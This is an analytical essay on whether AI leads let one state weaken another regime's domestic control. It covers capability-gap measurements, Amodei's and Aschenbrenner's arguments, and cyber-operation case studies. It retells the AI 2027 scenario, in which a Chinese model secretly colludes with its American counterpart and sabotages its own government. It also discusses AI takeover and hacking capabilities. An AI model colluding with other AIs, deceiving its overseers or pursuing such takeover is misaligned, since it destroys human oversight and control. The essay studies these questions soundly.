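# Can a leading state's AI undermine a rival regime's control at home?

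## What does it mean for one state's AI to reach into another's domestic control?

Domestic control is a government's ability to watch, inform, police and, if it chooses, coerce its own population and officials. Every government has some of it, and authoritarian governments depend on it most. Artificial intelligence automates parts of this work. Software can transcribe phone calls, match faces in camera footage and sort millions of posts in a day, which once took a police service many clerks. The people being watched usually have no comparable tools, so a regime whose AI is a year behind the world's best may still have all it needs to control them.

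In a given rivalry, the leading state is the one with the most capable AI, whatever its form of government, and the lagging state is a rival with weaker AI. The leading state might be able to use its AI to break into the lagging state's police databases or read its ministers' messages. If so, a second-best system that was good enough against citizens, who don't run data centres, may fail against a foreign state that does. "Reach" here means a foreign state's ability to weaken, use or get round another government's domestic control. How much reach a lead in AI gives is disputed, and depends first on what a regime's control consists of.

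### The four parts of control

A government needs information about its population. Police can't arrest the organiser of a strike, for example, without knowing who it is. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, went further than most in gathering such information before the computer age. In 1989 it had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants in a country of some 16 million people. Much of their work was listening, opening letters and filing, the kind of work AI replaces most directly.

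A regime also needs some control over what people hear. China's national filtering system, the Great Firewall, blocks Google, Facebook and Wikipedia, and the platforms inside it delete posts that the authorities dislike. This censorship is meant both to hide facts and to keep people from seeing how many others share their anger, which makes them less likely to risk protesting.

A regime also needs people to carry out its orders. On 22 December 1989 the Romanian army went over to the protesters, and Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, fled Bucharest by helicopter the same day. His security service had files on many Romanians, but these were no use to him once the army had changed sides.

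The last part is agreement among the elite, the few dozen or few hundred people who could replace the ruler. In October 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership called him back from a holiday on the Black Sea and removed him, though there had been no mass protest or mutiny against him.

AI helps a regime more with some of these four than with others. It does much of the watching and censoring, but it can do less with soldiers and ministers. A ruler can have software read his generals' messages, which may reveal disloyalty but does not make the generals loyal.

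### Absolute and relative capability

A state's absolute capability is what its AI can do, regardless of what anyone else has. Its relative capability is how that AI compares with a rival's.

A city's police might use an AI model to search camera footage for people who attended a banned rally, and the model might correctly identify 90 out of every 100. If a foreign laboratory built a model a year later that could identify 99, the city's police would still find their 90. This kind of policing requires a model that is accurate enough, and once a regime's model has passed that threshold, it matters little to the regime whether the model is the world's best or second best.

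Suppose the software on the server that stores the footage has 100 exploitable flaws, and the regime's AI finds and repairs 90 of them. If a foreign state's AI finds only the same 90, an intruder has no way in. If it finds those 90 and seven more, the intruder has seven ways in, and one may be enough. If the regime's AI improves the next year and repairs 95, but the foreign AI also improves and finds all 100, the intruder still has five ways in.

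So policing citizens seems to require absolute capability, while holding off a rival seems to require relative capability, but the two jobs can merge. If protesters use a foreign model to write posts that slip past the censor's filter, the filter has to cope with that model's abilities as well as those of the protesters, and domestic policing has become a contest between states. Relative capability is also not all that matters against a rival, because an attacker with better AI still can't exploit a flaw in a machine it can't reach. Much therefore depends on exposure, the share of a regime's control systems, officials and population that a foreign state can reach, and any formal condition for a regime's survival has to include it alongside the gap in AI.

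### Four routes in

The most direct route is to break into the computer systems a regime uses to govern. This mainly attacks its information about the population. An intruder can erase a watch list, disable a camera network or, less noticeably, copy the files and leave everything running. Broadcasters and censorship filters also rely on computer systems, so the same skills can damage the regime's control over what people hear.

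Intelligence collection most affects the security forces and the elite. Spy agencies have long intercepted more than their linguists could read, and AI removes much of that limit by translating, summarising and cross-referencing the material. A foreign state wants personal information from it, such as which colonel is in debt or which minister expects to lose his post. It can use this information to recruit people or expose them, or simply let the leaders learn that somebody among them is talking.

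An influence operation is a coordinated effort, often under false identities, to change what people in another country believe or do. It targets the government's control over what people hear. AI makes it easier to write as locals do and to run many invented personas at once. Some operations might target a few hundred officers rather than the general public, for example with a forged order or a faked recording.

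Support for dissidents works through people inside the country. A foreign state can supply circumvention tools, such as VPNs and satellite terminals, that get around censorship, and it can give access to AI models that the regime would rather keep out. These tools bring in outside news, and some also hide their users from the police, so they weaken both censorship and surveillance. But the users bear the risk, since they may go to prison if a tool fails.

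None of the four directly changes anyone's loyalty. A machine can copy a file or get past a filter, but an army changes sides only when its officers decide to, and a foreign state can at most change what those officers know and expect.

Reach means acting on a rival government's machines, officials or people without going through the government itself. It leaves the police, the censors and the ministries in place and works on them or through them, whereas in conquest soldiers remove the government and impose another kind of control. Both can happen in the same war, as they did in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. Reach also differs from ordinary diplomacy, such as sanctions, treaty offers and public protests, which is aimed at the government, and the government knows about it and decides how to respond. Reach can be secret or open. Subversion, which means secretly exploiting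 weaknesses in another state's systems or society to turn them against it, is one form, but Radio Free Europe broadcast openly into the Soviet bloc during the Cold War and still weakened censorship there.

### How large the gap is

Most published estimates compare the United States with China, and they usually measure the gap by how many months ago the best US model was only as good as the best Chinese model is today. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, measures this with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it counts back from the best Chinese score to the last day on which the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old.

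In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the most capable models then available. By July, the lag was shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber skills, it was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026, a lag of four months. CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, based on which tasks each model solves. On the resulting scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves the task ten times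 in eleven.

A month later the gap appeared to vanish. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counted 19 wins over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But after joint cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre, their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model significantly below the latest frontier systems. Among independent commentators, the newsletter Interconnects suggested a gap of three to five months, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, said at least four and guessed six.

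The 2026 measurements suggest that China's lag is four to eight months, with the lower figures more recent. That gap may change. Z.ai said in August that its next model, GLM-5.3, had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) projected a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

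Percentages suggest a much closer race. A Stanford report early in 2026 had Anthropic's best model just 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. A small percentage and a lag of several months are compatible, because the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. These are some of the scores from CAISI's July assessment, in percent:

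| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 (China) | Opus 4.8 (US) | GPT-5.5 (US) | Mythos Preview (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

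In the first two rows, the Chinese model has practically caught up because there is little left to gain. In the last row, each model received a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and had to build the most powerful attack it could. The best US model scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. None of these benchmarks tests police work, but the pattern fits the distinction between absolute and relative capability. If sorting posts and matching faces resemble the tasks in the top rows, a regime with a lagging model is barely worse off at them but at a serious disadvantage in the contest over its own servers.

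Measuring the lag in months can also mislead when comparing different periods. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was at least seven points below the top US model on Epoch AI's index, a lag of about eight months. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average, and by eight points. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them. The comparison is rough because the later figures are for open-weight models rather than Chinese ones, though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. On these numbers, the lag has halved in months but has not shrunk in capability, because the frontier now moves faster.

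Estimates of the gap in months omit two further factors. The first is how much computing power each state has. The United States has 74% of the world's computing power for AI, by a White House estimate that Osmonbekov cites, and Epoch AI calculated in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic alone had spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together. A state that wants to search thousands of foreign networks or read millions of intercepted messages needs to run many copies of a model at once, so the state with more computing power could reach further even if both had equally good models. The second factor is where the lagging state's capability comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China could build from its own chips, talent and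 data from what it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. To the extent that they are right about what China derives from the United States, the leading state can widen the gap by cutting off that source.

States without a frontier developer of their own are still fairly close to the frontier, at least on paper, because they can download the models China publishes. Many do, and Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. A ministry in such a state can therefore use its own machines to run a model perhaps four months behind the best closed ones. A national developer does not guarantee a better model. Mistral Medium 3, a French model of May 2025, scored about level on Epoch AI's index with an Anthropic model from the previous October, and below DeepSeek-R1, which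 anyone could have downloaded in January. CAISI notes that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get round the developer's safeguards, and on ten of the attack-building tasks GLM-5.2 did not refuse once.

These states mostly lack hardware and people. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, a single copy fills the memory of about twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips. Almost any government could assemble that many. But a government needs far more chips, and the staff to keep them working, to run enough copies to read a whole population's messages while others search its own software for flaws. Supply may also tighten. Semafor relayed a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese AI camps, though a government that has already downloaded a model's weights can keep using them.

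## Who argues that a lead in AI would let one state undermine another, and why?

Nobody has shown that a lead of four to eight months lets one government break another's control at home. The people who expect AI to make this possible are mostly thinking of a later period, when models outperform human experts at nearly everything. They argue from analogies and scenarios, and most write more about conquest than about undermining a regime, so readers have to infer what their arguments imply for domestic control.

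### Amodei's argument

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of what he calls powerful AI. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. His shorthand for it is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His argument about states runs roughly like this:

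- Suppose one state's military controls such a system and other states have nothing equivalent. It could probably get into any computer system in the world, make sense of the communications it found there, fit propaganda to each individual and plan strategy better than any human staff.
- Other states could counter these abilities only with AI of comparable power, running in comparable numbers.
- Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leading state's advantage may grow until nobody can catch up.
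- A state without comparable AI therefore could not defend itself. Amodei likens the contest to "a war between humans and mice".

He concludes that democracies should refuse to sell China chips and chip-making equipment, supply AI to their own armed forces and spy agencies, and help those agencies "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". (In 2024 he had proposed AI tools for dissidents.) He gives no example of such an operation, and his other proposals rule some out. He wants an international taboo on large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI, and would treat some of it as a crime against humanity. A foreign influence operation against a whole population would be hard to tell apart from what he wants to ban, though breaking into a police database would not raise the same problem.

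The argument depends mostly on the claim about countermeasures. That claim is most convincing for contests in which each side keeps responding to the other, such as the search for software flaws. Amodei thinks attack and defence may be better balanced in computer security than in biology, but adds in a footnote that this balance would not help a state facing the most powerful AI. The argument does not cover a regime that reduces its exposure instead, for example by keeping its watch list on a machine with no network connection.

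The conclusion also needs a firmer claim about a growing advantage. Amodei calls it a risk, and he doubts that export controls can hold autocracies back for more than a few years, because after that they will make their own chips. If the lead compounds, a few years may be enough to make it permanent. If it doesn't, the lagging state only has to survive the few years in which the leading state is ahead.

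### Rival states level, citizens far behind

Amodei also worries about a world in which no state has such a lead. If several powers had powerful AI and none could overpower the others, the world could split into autocratic spheres like those in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each government could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with.

Both claims apply the same rule, that whoever lacks comparable AI loses to an opponent that has it, whether that opponent is a foreign state or their own government. When two governments have comparable AI, neither can undermine the other's control at home, and each population faces its own rulers without outside help. On this reasoning, a regime needs AI that is capable enough to control its people and comparable to its rivals' AI.

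Amodei's wording doesn't settle how close to the leader a state must be to defend itself. The comparison with mice assumes a gap so large that the weaker side can't even understand what is being done to it, while the autocratic spheres assume almost no gap. China, four to eight months behind, fits neither description. In the main text, a defender needs "comparably powerful AI", which a close second might well have, but in the footnote only first place seems to count. If the footnote is right, any lead is enough, and the autocratic spheres could last only while the powers were tied. If the main text is right, a regime within some unstated distance of the frontier is safe from outsiders, though its own people have no protection from it.

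Amodei also argues that the defender needs as many AI systems as the attacker, so its supply of chips matters as well as how many months its AI is behind. He estimates that China is several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi doubts that a balance of power among AI systems would hold. People manage to keep one, with great effort, partly because each person can only be in one place, can only think so much and eventually dies. AI systems have none of these limits, and one may run on orders of magnitude more hardware than another. Governments will differ in hardware too. Zvi also objects that Amodei imagines powerful AI staying much the same for years after it arrives, when its owners would immediately use it to build something stronger. If he is right, any period of near-equality between states would be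 short, and so would any protection it gave a lagging regime.

### Earlier forms of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design a better machine, which could design an even better one.

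KatjaGrace (2014) led an online reading group through Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 7*, and its members tested the idea against historical cases. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. They also discussed Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards each. Sceptics pointed out that disease did much of the killing and that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined the discussion some years later, thought the rebels made the comparison better, because an AI taking over the world might also look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. That is closer to undermining a state than to conquering it, because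 the outsider brings a plan and an advantage while people with their own grievances do most of the fighting.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the same discussion that only a rapid and unexpected jump in capability was likely to give anyone a decisive advantage. The group was considering an estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that a thousandfold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A leading state would need a much smaller gain. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so on the same crude measure a threefold gain would let it match everyone else combined, and undermining one rival should take less than that.

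Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied the argument to China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's 20- to 30-year lead in military technology over Iraq in 1991. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31. If AI began to improve itself quickly, he thinks a lead of months could be enough, perhaps through superhuman hacking that shut down the other side's forces. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes an interview in which he listed "whether the CCP survives" among the things at stake.

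The Gulf War is a poor guide to that last question, because Saddam Hussein stayed in power after losing it. Within weeks his remaining forces had put down uprisings in the south and north, and he ruled most of Iraq until a full invasion in 2003. The coalition used technology decades ahead of his to destroy his army in the field, but his police kept working and the units that protected him stayed loyal. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make dictators safer at home, since robotic soldiers and police who obey one man would remove the danger of coups and revolts. He holds much the same pair of beliefs as Amodei.

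Aschenbrenner and Amodei both stand to gain if people believe them. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, and Amodei's company provides AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. Their reasoning may still be right, but these interests are a reason to check each step instead of relying on the two men's inside knowledge.

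### The coup in AI 2027

In 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario with two endings, one of which has the Chinese government fall. The lead in AI contributes less to that fall than one might expect, though this ending is often the first example people cite when they discuss AI and regime change.

At the end of 2027, the American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent have AI of similar ability, and both have security strong enough to prevent effective cyberattacks by the other. But OpenBrain has five times the computing power, and by February 2028 it is ahead. Its AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. The United States gradually gains the advantage in cyberattacks and uses it to slow Chinese AI research by 40%. American officials ask their model for advice, and the president chooses one of the strategies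 it offers, which is to race ahead until the United States can crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot".

The coup instead begins with a deal that DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, secretly offers its American counterpart in July 2028. DeepCent-2 has its own goals and no loyalty to the Chinese government, and it agrees to let the Americans replace that government in return for a share of the resources in space. The two models disguise the deal as a peace treaty. Both countries sign it and then begin installing chips that can run only an AI built to enforce the secret terms. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China. The party tries to suppress them, but its AI systems sabotage the attempt, and a bloodless coup aided by drones leads to elections.

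In this story, the Chinese model is never far behind the American one. The regime falls because its own AI was disloyal, and the American lead contributes less directly. DeepCent could not slow down to make its model trustworthy without falling further behind, so it settled for a quick method that seemed likely to work. Later, America got better terms in the bargain because it was stronger.

The ending also suggests that automated enforcers may not make a ruler safe. An army changes sides when many officers each decide to, but a regime policed by copies of a single model could lose all of them at once if a foreign state subverted that model. This depends on the regime having automated most of its coercion, which no government has done so far.

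Kokotajlo and his colleagues call the ending a forecast, not a recommendation, and say it assumes optimistic technical progress in making AI trustworthy. They now recommend a quite different course in a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, so superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

### Pressure from outside without any intrusion

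The economist Bryan Caplan gives a reason to think that free countries weaken totalitarian ones simply by existing. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he asks whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by luck. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he reads the record as showing that they ended either because foreign armies defeated them or because new leaders made them less totalitarian.

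Caplan published the core of his argument early, in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), and calls it the totalitarian dilemma. He argues that a regime lasts only if it solves the problem of succession. But while freer countries exist, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn demoralises them. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with and so would escape the dilemma, which is why Caplan considers movement towards one the great political danger. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy extends the point to ordinary subjects. They may become discontented when they see how people live elsewhere and push the state into reforms that bring it down, as happened in the Soviet bloc.

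It is hard to say how much of the Soviet collapse came from outside, and Caplan's own later account leans toward internal causes. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, he argues that revolutions bring ruthless believers to the top, while settled regimes attract cautious careerists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. He sees Mikhail Gorbachev as a careerist who didn't realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have kept him in power, and who was too squeamish for that. A reader had suggested that Western prosperity played a part, but Caplan's reply doesn't mention it. North Korea also fits the theory poorly, because it has lasted since 1948 next to a South that became far richer, though it lets very few of its people see the difference.

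Rivals may even help a regime survive. The three super-states in Orwell's novel are permanently at war and "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn", in a passage that Caplan discusses in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*. War gives each ruler an excuse for repression. The effect of a leading state's AI therefore depends on how people in a lagging state experience it. Seeing it bring new medicines and higher incomes abroad undermines their regime, as Caplan describes, while seeing it used to hack power stations and forge broadcasts does more to help their rulers justify repression.

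AI could also ease Caplan's dilemma. A regime that once had to send its brightest students to foreign universities can now download a capable model to teach them at home. That may not be enough to keep up with the frontier, but it would let the regime learn from its rivals while fewer of its future leaders live among them.

### The case against

Even if AI becomes as capable as Amodei expects, it may not loosen a rival government's control. An officer deciding whether to obey an order to shoot bases his choice on what he thinks the other officers will do, and they are guessing about him. No one knows the answer beforehand, so even a model with access to all their messages could not reliably predict it. Recruiting a spy takes time because it requires trust, and Amodei himself allows that the response time of the physical world may limit powerful AI. His example of mice also illustrates the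 limits of intelligence, since people are far cleverer than mice and still share most cities with them.

The best reply is that AI makes it easy to attempt recruitment on a large scale. A foreign agency that can approach 10,000 officials doesn't need to know which ten will cooperate. This works for espionage, where a few successes are very valuable, but it works less well for a coup, because one official who reports the approach may expose everyone else.

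A further objection is that a lead doesn't last. Kokotajlo (2019) sets out this objection before arguing against it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. On this view, large sudden jumps are unrealistic, rivals will be only slightly behind, and they will band together against the leader. The gap measured in 2026 fits this view fairly well. Theft could shrink the gap further, and Aschenbrenner warned that China might steal the trained parameters of American models.

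But a short lag can still leave a rival far behind in capability if progress speeds up. If AI research starts to move ten times as fast, a rival six months behind is missing what used to be five years of progress. The lag might shorten at the same time, but in 2026 a shorter lag did not mean a smaller difference in capability. Catching up also doesn't undo earlier intrusions. If an intruder copies a regime's files in March and the regime repairs the flaw in September, the intruder still has the files.

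Nuclear weapons are an obstacle, because China, Russia and North Korea all have them and rulers who are about to lose power have less reason than usual to hold back. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove this obstacle by finding submarines and mobile launchers, so that the leading state could destroy them before they fired. Amodei is less certain, but thinks AI might interfere with the satellites that detect launches or with the people who operate the weapons. He adds that a state might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense.

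That last possibility, a campaign with no clear moment of attack, matters most for undermining a regime, but it is hard to carry out with a short lead. Such a campaign has to be gradual, which gives the lagging state time to catch up. A campaign quick enough to exploit a lead of a few months is easier to recognise as an attack. A leading state could avoid this trade-off if its lead lasted several years, or if the damage looked like the result of the regime's own incompetence, but it couldn't count on either.

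The remaining objection, which would apply even if undermining worked, is that the policy could provoke a dangerous response. Scholars of international relations call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which then arms in response. If democracies announce that they mean to disrupt autocracies from within, their rulers will conclude that falling behind in AI could cause them to lose power. Those rulers would have good reason to race harder, skip safety tests, steal models and perhaps sabotage foreign AI projects. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI that proposes destroying China from the inside also warns that China might notice and go to war. Zvi, like Amodei, supports export controls, but he thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely.

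Amodei answers that the race is already under way. He sees no way to persuade autocracies to stop, given how valuable AI is and how hard an agreement would be to enforce. He argues that denying them chips would instead give democracies a lead of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner similarly says that a lead of only two months leaves no margin for safety. These are decent arguments for having a lead, but much weaker arguments for using it inside another country, because doing so gives the other government more reason to close the gap and so uses up the margin that both men want to keep.

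### What evidence would separate the two sides

The disagreement over countermeasures is the easiest to test. Researchers could build copies of a ministry's network, give the attackers the newest model and the defenders one that is three, six or twelve months older, and then repeat the exercise with fewer machines connected to the outside. If Amodei's footnote is right, the defenders should lose whenever their model is older. If a slightly older model still counts as "comparable", they should hold out when the lag is short enough. The repeat runs would also show whether disconnecting machines helps the defenders more than a newer model does.

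The indexes that already track American and Chinese models should show whether a lead keeps growing, measured by the difference in capability rather than the lag in months. If Amodei is right that a lead reinforces itself, that difference should widen as AI takes over more of the research, but it should stay level or narrow if copying keeps pace.

Claims about politics are harder to test, but deep intrusions into real governments do happen, and the two sides should expect different results from them. Someone who thinks intelligence is what politics lacks should expect officers and officials to start defecting once a foreign state knows enough about them. A sceptic should expect stolen files, dead commanders and a government whose orders are still obeyed. Caplan's two explanations also lead to different predictions. If foreign example wears a regime down, belief should fade first among officials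 who have lived abroad. If careerists replace believers, it should fade with each generation, even in a country that keeps its officials at home.

The nuclear question may remain unanswered. Governments can observe how a nuclear state responds to espionage or a damaged power grid, but they can learn little from this about what its rulers would do if they believed a foreign AI was about to remove them.

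## Can AI open the computer systems through which a rival regime rules?

Testers can measure AI's contribution more directly for hacking a rival government's computers than for other ways of undermining the regime. They can time a model as it attacks a test network, and the companies that run the models can sometimes watch real intruders use them. By December 2026, the best models could take over a fairly well-secured test network in an afternoon. Whether that skill would weaken a regime depends on what an intruder can do once inside and how fast the network's owner fixes the security flaws.

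### What a regime runs on computers

Police keep the population register, criminal records and watch lists in databases, which officers at a checkpoint can search from a phone. An intruder who copies these files learns whom the regime watches and perhaps who informs for it. An intruder who can also change the files could remove a wanted organiser from a watch list or add a loyal general to it.

Telephone and internet companies carry everyone's calls and messages, know roughly where every phone is, and house the equipment the police use to listen in. Many countries have only a few operators, which makes it easier for the government to tap or cut the network. It also means a foreign state has to get into only a few companies.

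Governments pay soldiers and police through banks, and police who aren't paid have less reason to report for work. State television depends on servers, transmitters and satellite links, so an intruder might replace the news for a few minutes, until an engineer disconnects the system.

Some of a regime's power doesn't depend on computer systems. An informer can report in person, and a battalion commander can give an order without a server.

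### How an intruder gets from one machine to the rest

The American consultancy Booz Allen divides an intrusion into seven stages in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The intruder scans the target for weaknesses, gets into one machine and makes sure he can return. He then collects passwords and other credentials, uses them to gain an administrator's powers, and moves to other machines until he reaches what he came for. The first machine is seldom the important one. It may belong to a clerk who opened an attachment, and the watch list may be ten machines away.

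The system's owner can end an intrusion at any stage. An administrator who notices a strange log-in can change the passwords, delete the malicious program and repair the flaw, so an intruder who is discovered usually loses access.

### The subversive trilemma

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), builds a theory on that difference. Hackers and undercover spies, he argues, both work by secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system that somebody else designed. This costs less than war and carries less risk, because the victim may never learn who was responsible. But it takes a lot of effort to stay hidden and to master an unfamiliar system, and that effort limits an operation in three respects:

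- Speed is how quickly an operation gets from its start to its effect. Hackers need time to learn how the target works and to find a way in.
- Intensity combines how badly the operation hurts each target with how many targets it hurts. Each additional machine is another chance for somebody to notice.
- Control is the hold that the hackers have over the target system and over the consequences of what they do to it. They know only the parts they have studied, and the rest may react in ways they did not expect.

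When hackers improve their speed, the size of their effects or their control, they tend to make the other two worse. Hackers who hurry study the target less, so they make mistakes and get caught. To cause bigger effects, they must get into more machines or better-guarded ones, which takes longer and gives them more to keep track of. To keep tight control, they must prepare for a long time and choose few targets.

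Maschmeyer concludes that an operation can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control. A fast, intense attack is likely to escape the attacker's control, and a fast, well-controlled one will probably have trivial effects. An intense, well-controlled attack takes years. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, took about five years to develop. It still spread far beyond the plant, and a Belarusian antivirus firm discovered it in 2010. Maschmeyer allows for exceptions when hackers are both extremely skilled and extremely lucky, which he calls "unicorn" scenarios.

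### Five Russian operations against Ukraine

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations between 2014 and 2017, using forensic reports, leaked emails and interviews in Ukraine. He attributes four of them to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russia's military intelligence service. He chose Ukraine because conditions there favoured the attacker. Russia had spies inside Ukrainian institutions and some of the world's best hackers, and much of Ukraine's industry used Russian technology. If the trade-offs limited Russia there, they should limit most states elsewhere.

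| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, May 2014 | 2–3 months | Malware disabled computers days before a presidential vote | Staff restored them from backups within about 20 hours |
| Power grid, December 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | Staff switched to manual control and restored it within six hours |
| Power grid, December 2016 | 31 months | A substation near Kyiv went down at night | Staff restored power by hand in 75 minutes |
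| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | Malware destroyed the data on some 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | Malware encrypted data at about 200 targets | The damage was reversible, and most victims were in Russia |

Only NotPetya had a measurable effect on the balance of power. Sandworm hid the malware in an automatic update of M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and the attack cut Ukraine's output for the year by about half a percent. But Sandworm had underestimated how far NotPetya would spread. It also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, and led to American sanctions and indictments. BadRabbit, which Sandworm built from much the same code but with tighter limits on its spread, achieved almost nothing. Ukraine kept moving towards the European Union throughout.

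The pattern fits the theory, though some of these failures look more like ordinary mistakes than unavoidable trade-offs. In 2014, the hackers overlooked the election commission's backups. In 2016, their malware could have damaged equipment, but they entered the network addresses in the wrong order. A more careful team, or an AI model checking the work, might have caught both errors, but better code would not have stopped engineers from restoring power by hand.

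Russia had strong reason to try harder once it launched its full invasion in 2022. In *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate* (2022), Maschmeyer reports that Sandworm attacked the grid again with code left over from 2016, but defenders found the code before it had any effect. An attack on the satellite company Viasat, timed for the start of the invasion, permanently disabled its customers' equipment and also cut off wind-farm operators across Europe. A Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss of communications", but Maschmeyer found no sign that the attack affected the fighting.

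### Healey's objections

Jason Healey, who has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, accepts that these trade-offs exist but thinks Maschmeyer concludes too much from them. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”* (2022), he treats secrecy as a fourth quantity that attackers can trade away. The Chinese group Hafnium, for example, barely tried to hide while it broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers. Healey also thinks Maschmeyer neglects attacks that reach thousands of victims through one supplier. When Russian hackers got into the software company SolarWinds, they gained access to 18,000 of its customers and exploited over a hundred.

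Healey adds that many small operations might together have an effect that no single one achieves, and that states have so far held back. A government that fears for its survival might accept more risk. He expects AI to favour attackers because only a few well-funded defenders will be able to afford their own AI.

In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer treats secrecy as a precondition, because even an intruder who cares little about hiding loses access if the owner discovers him too early. He argues that a larger scale makes it easier to lose control and harder to say what the attack is for, and that higher stakes tempt attackers towards more intense effects, which makes the trade-offs worse. New technology, including AI, may change how much control attackers lose by moving faster, but he doubts that it will eliminate the loss. He also notes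 that Hafnium and SolarWinds were espionage, while his theory covers only operations that disrupt or damage something.

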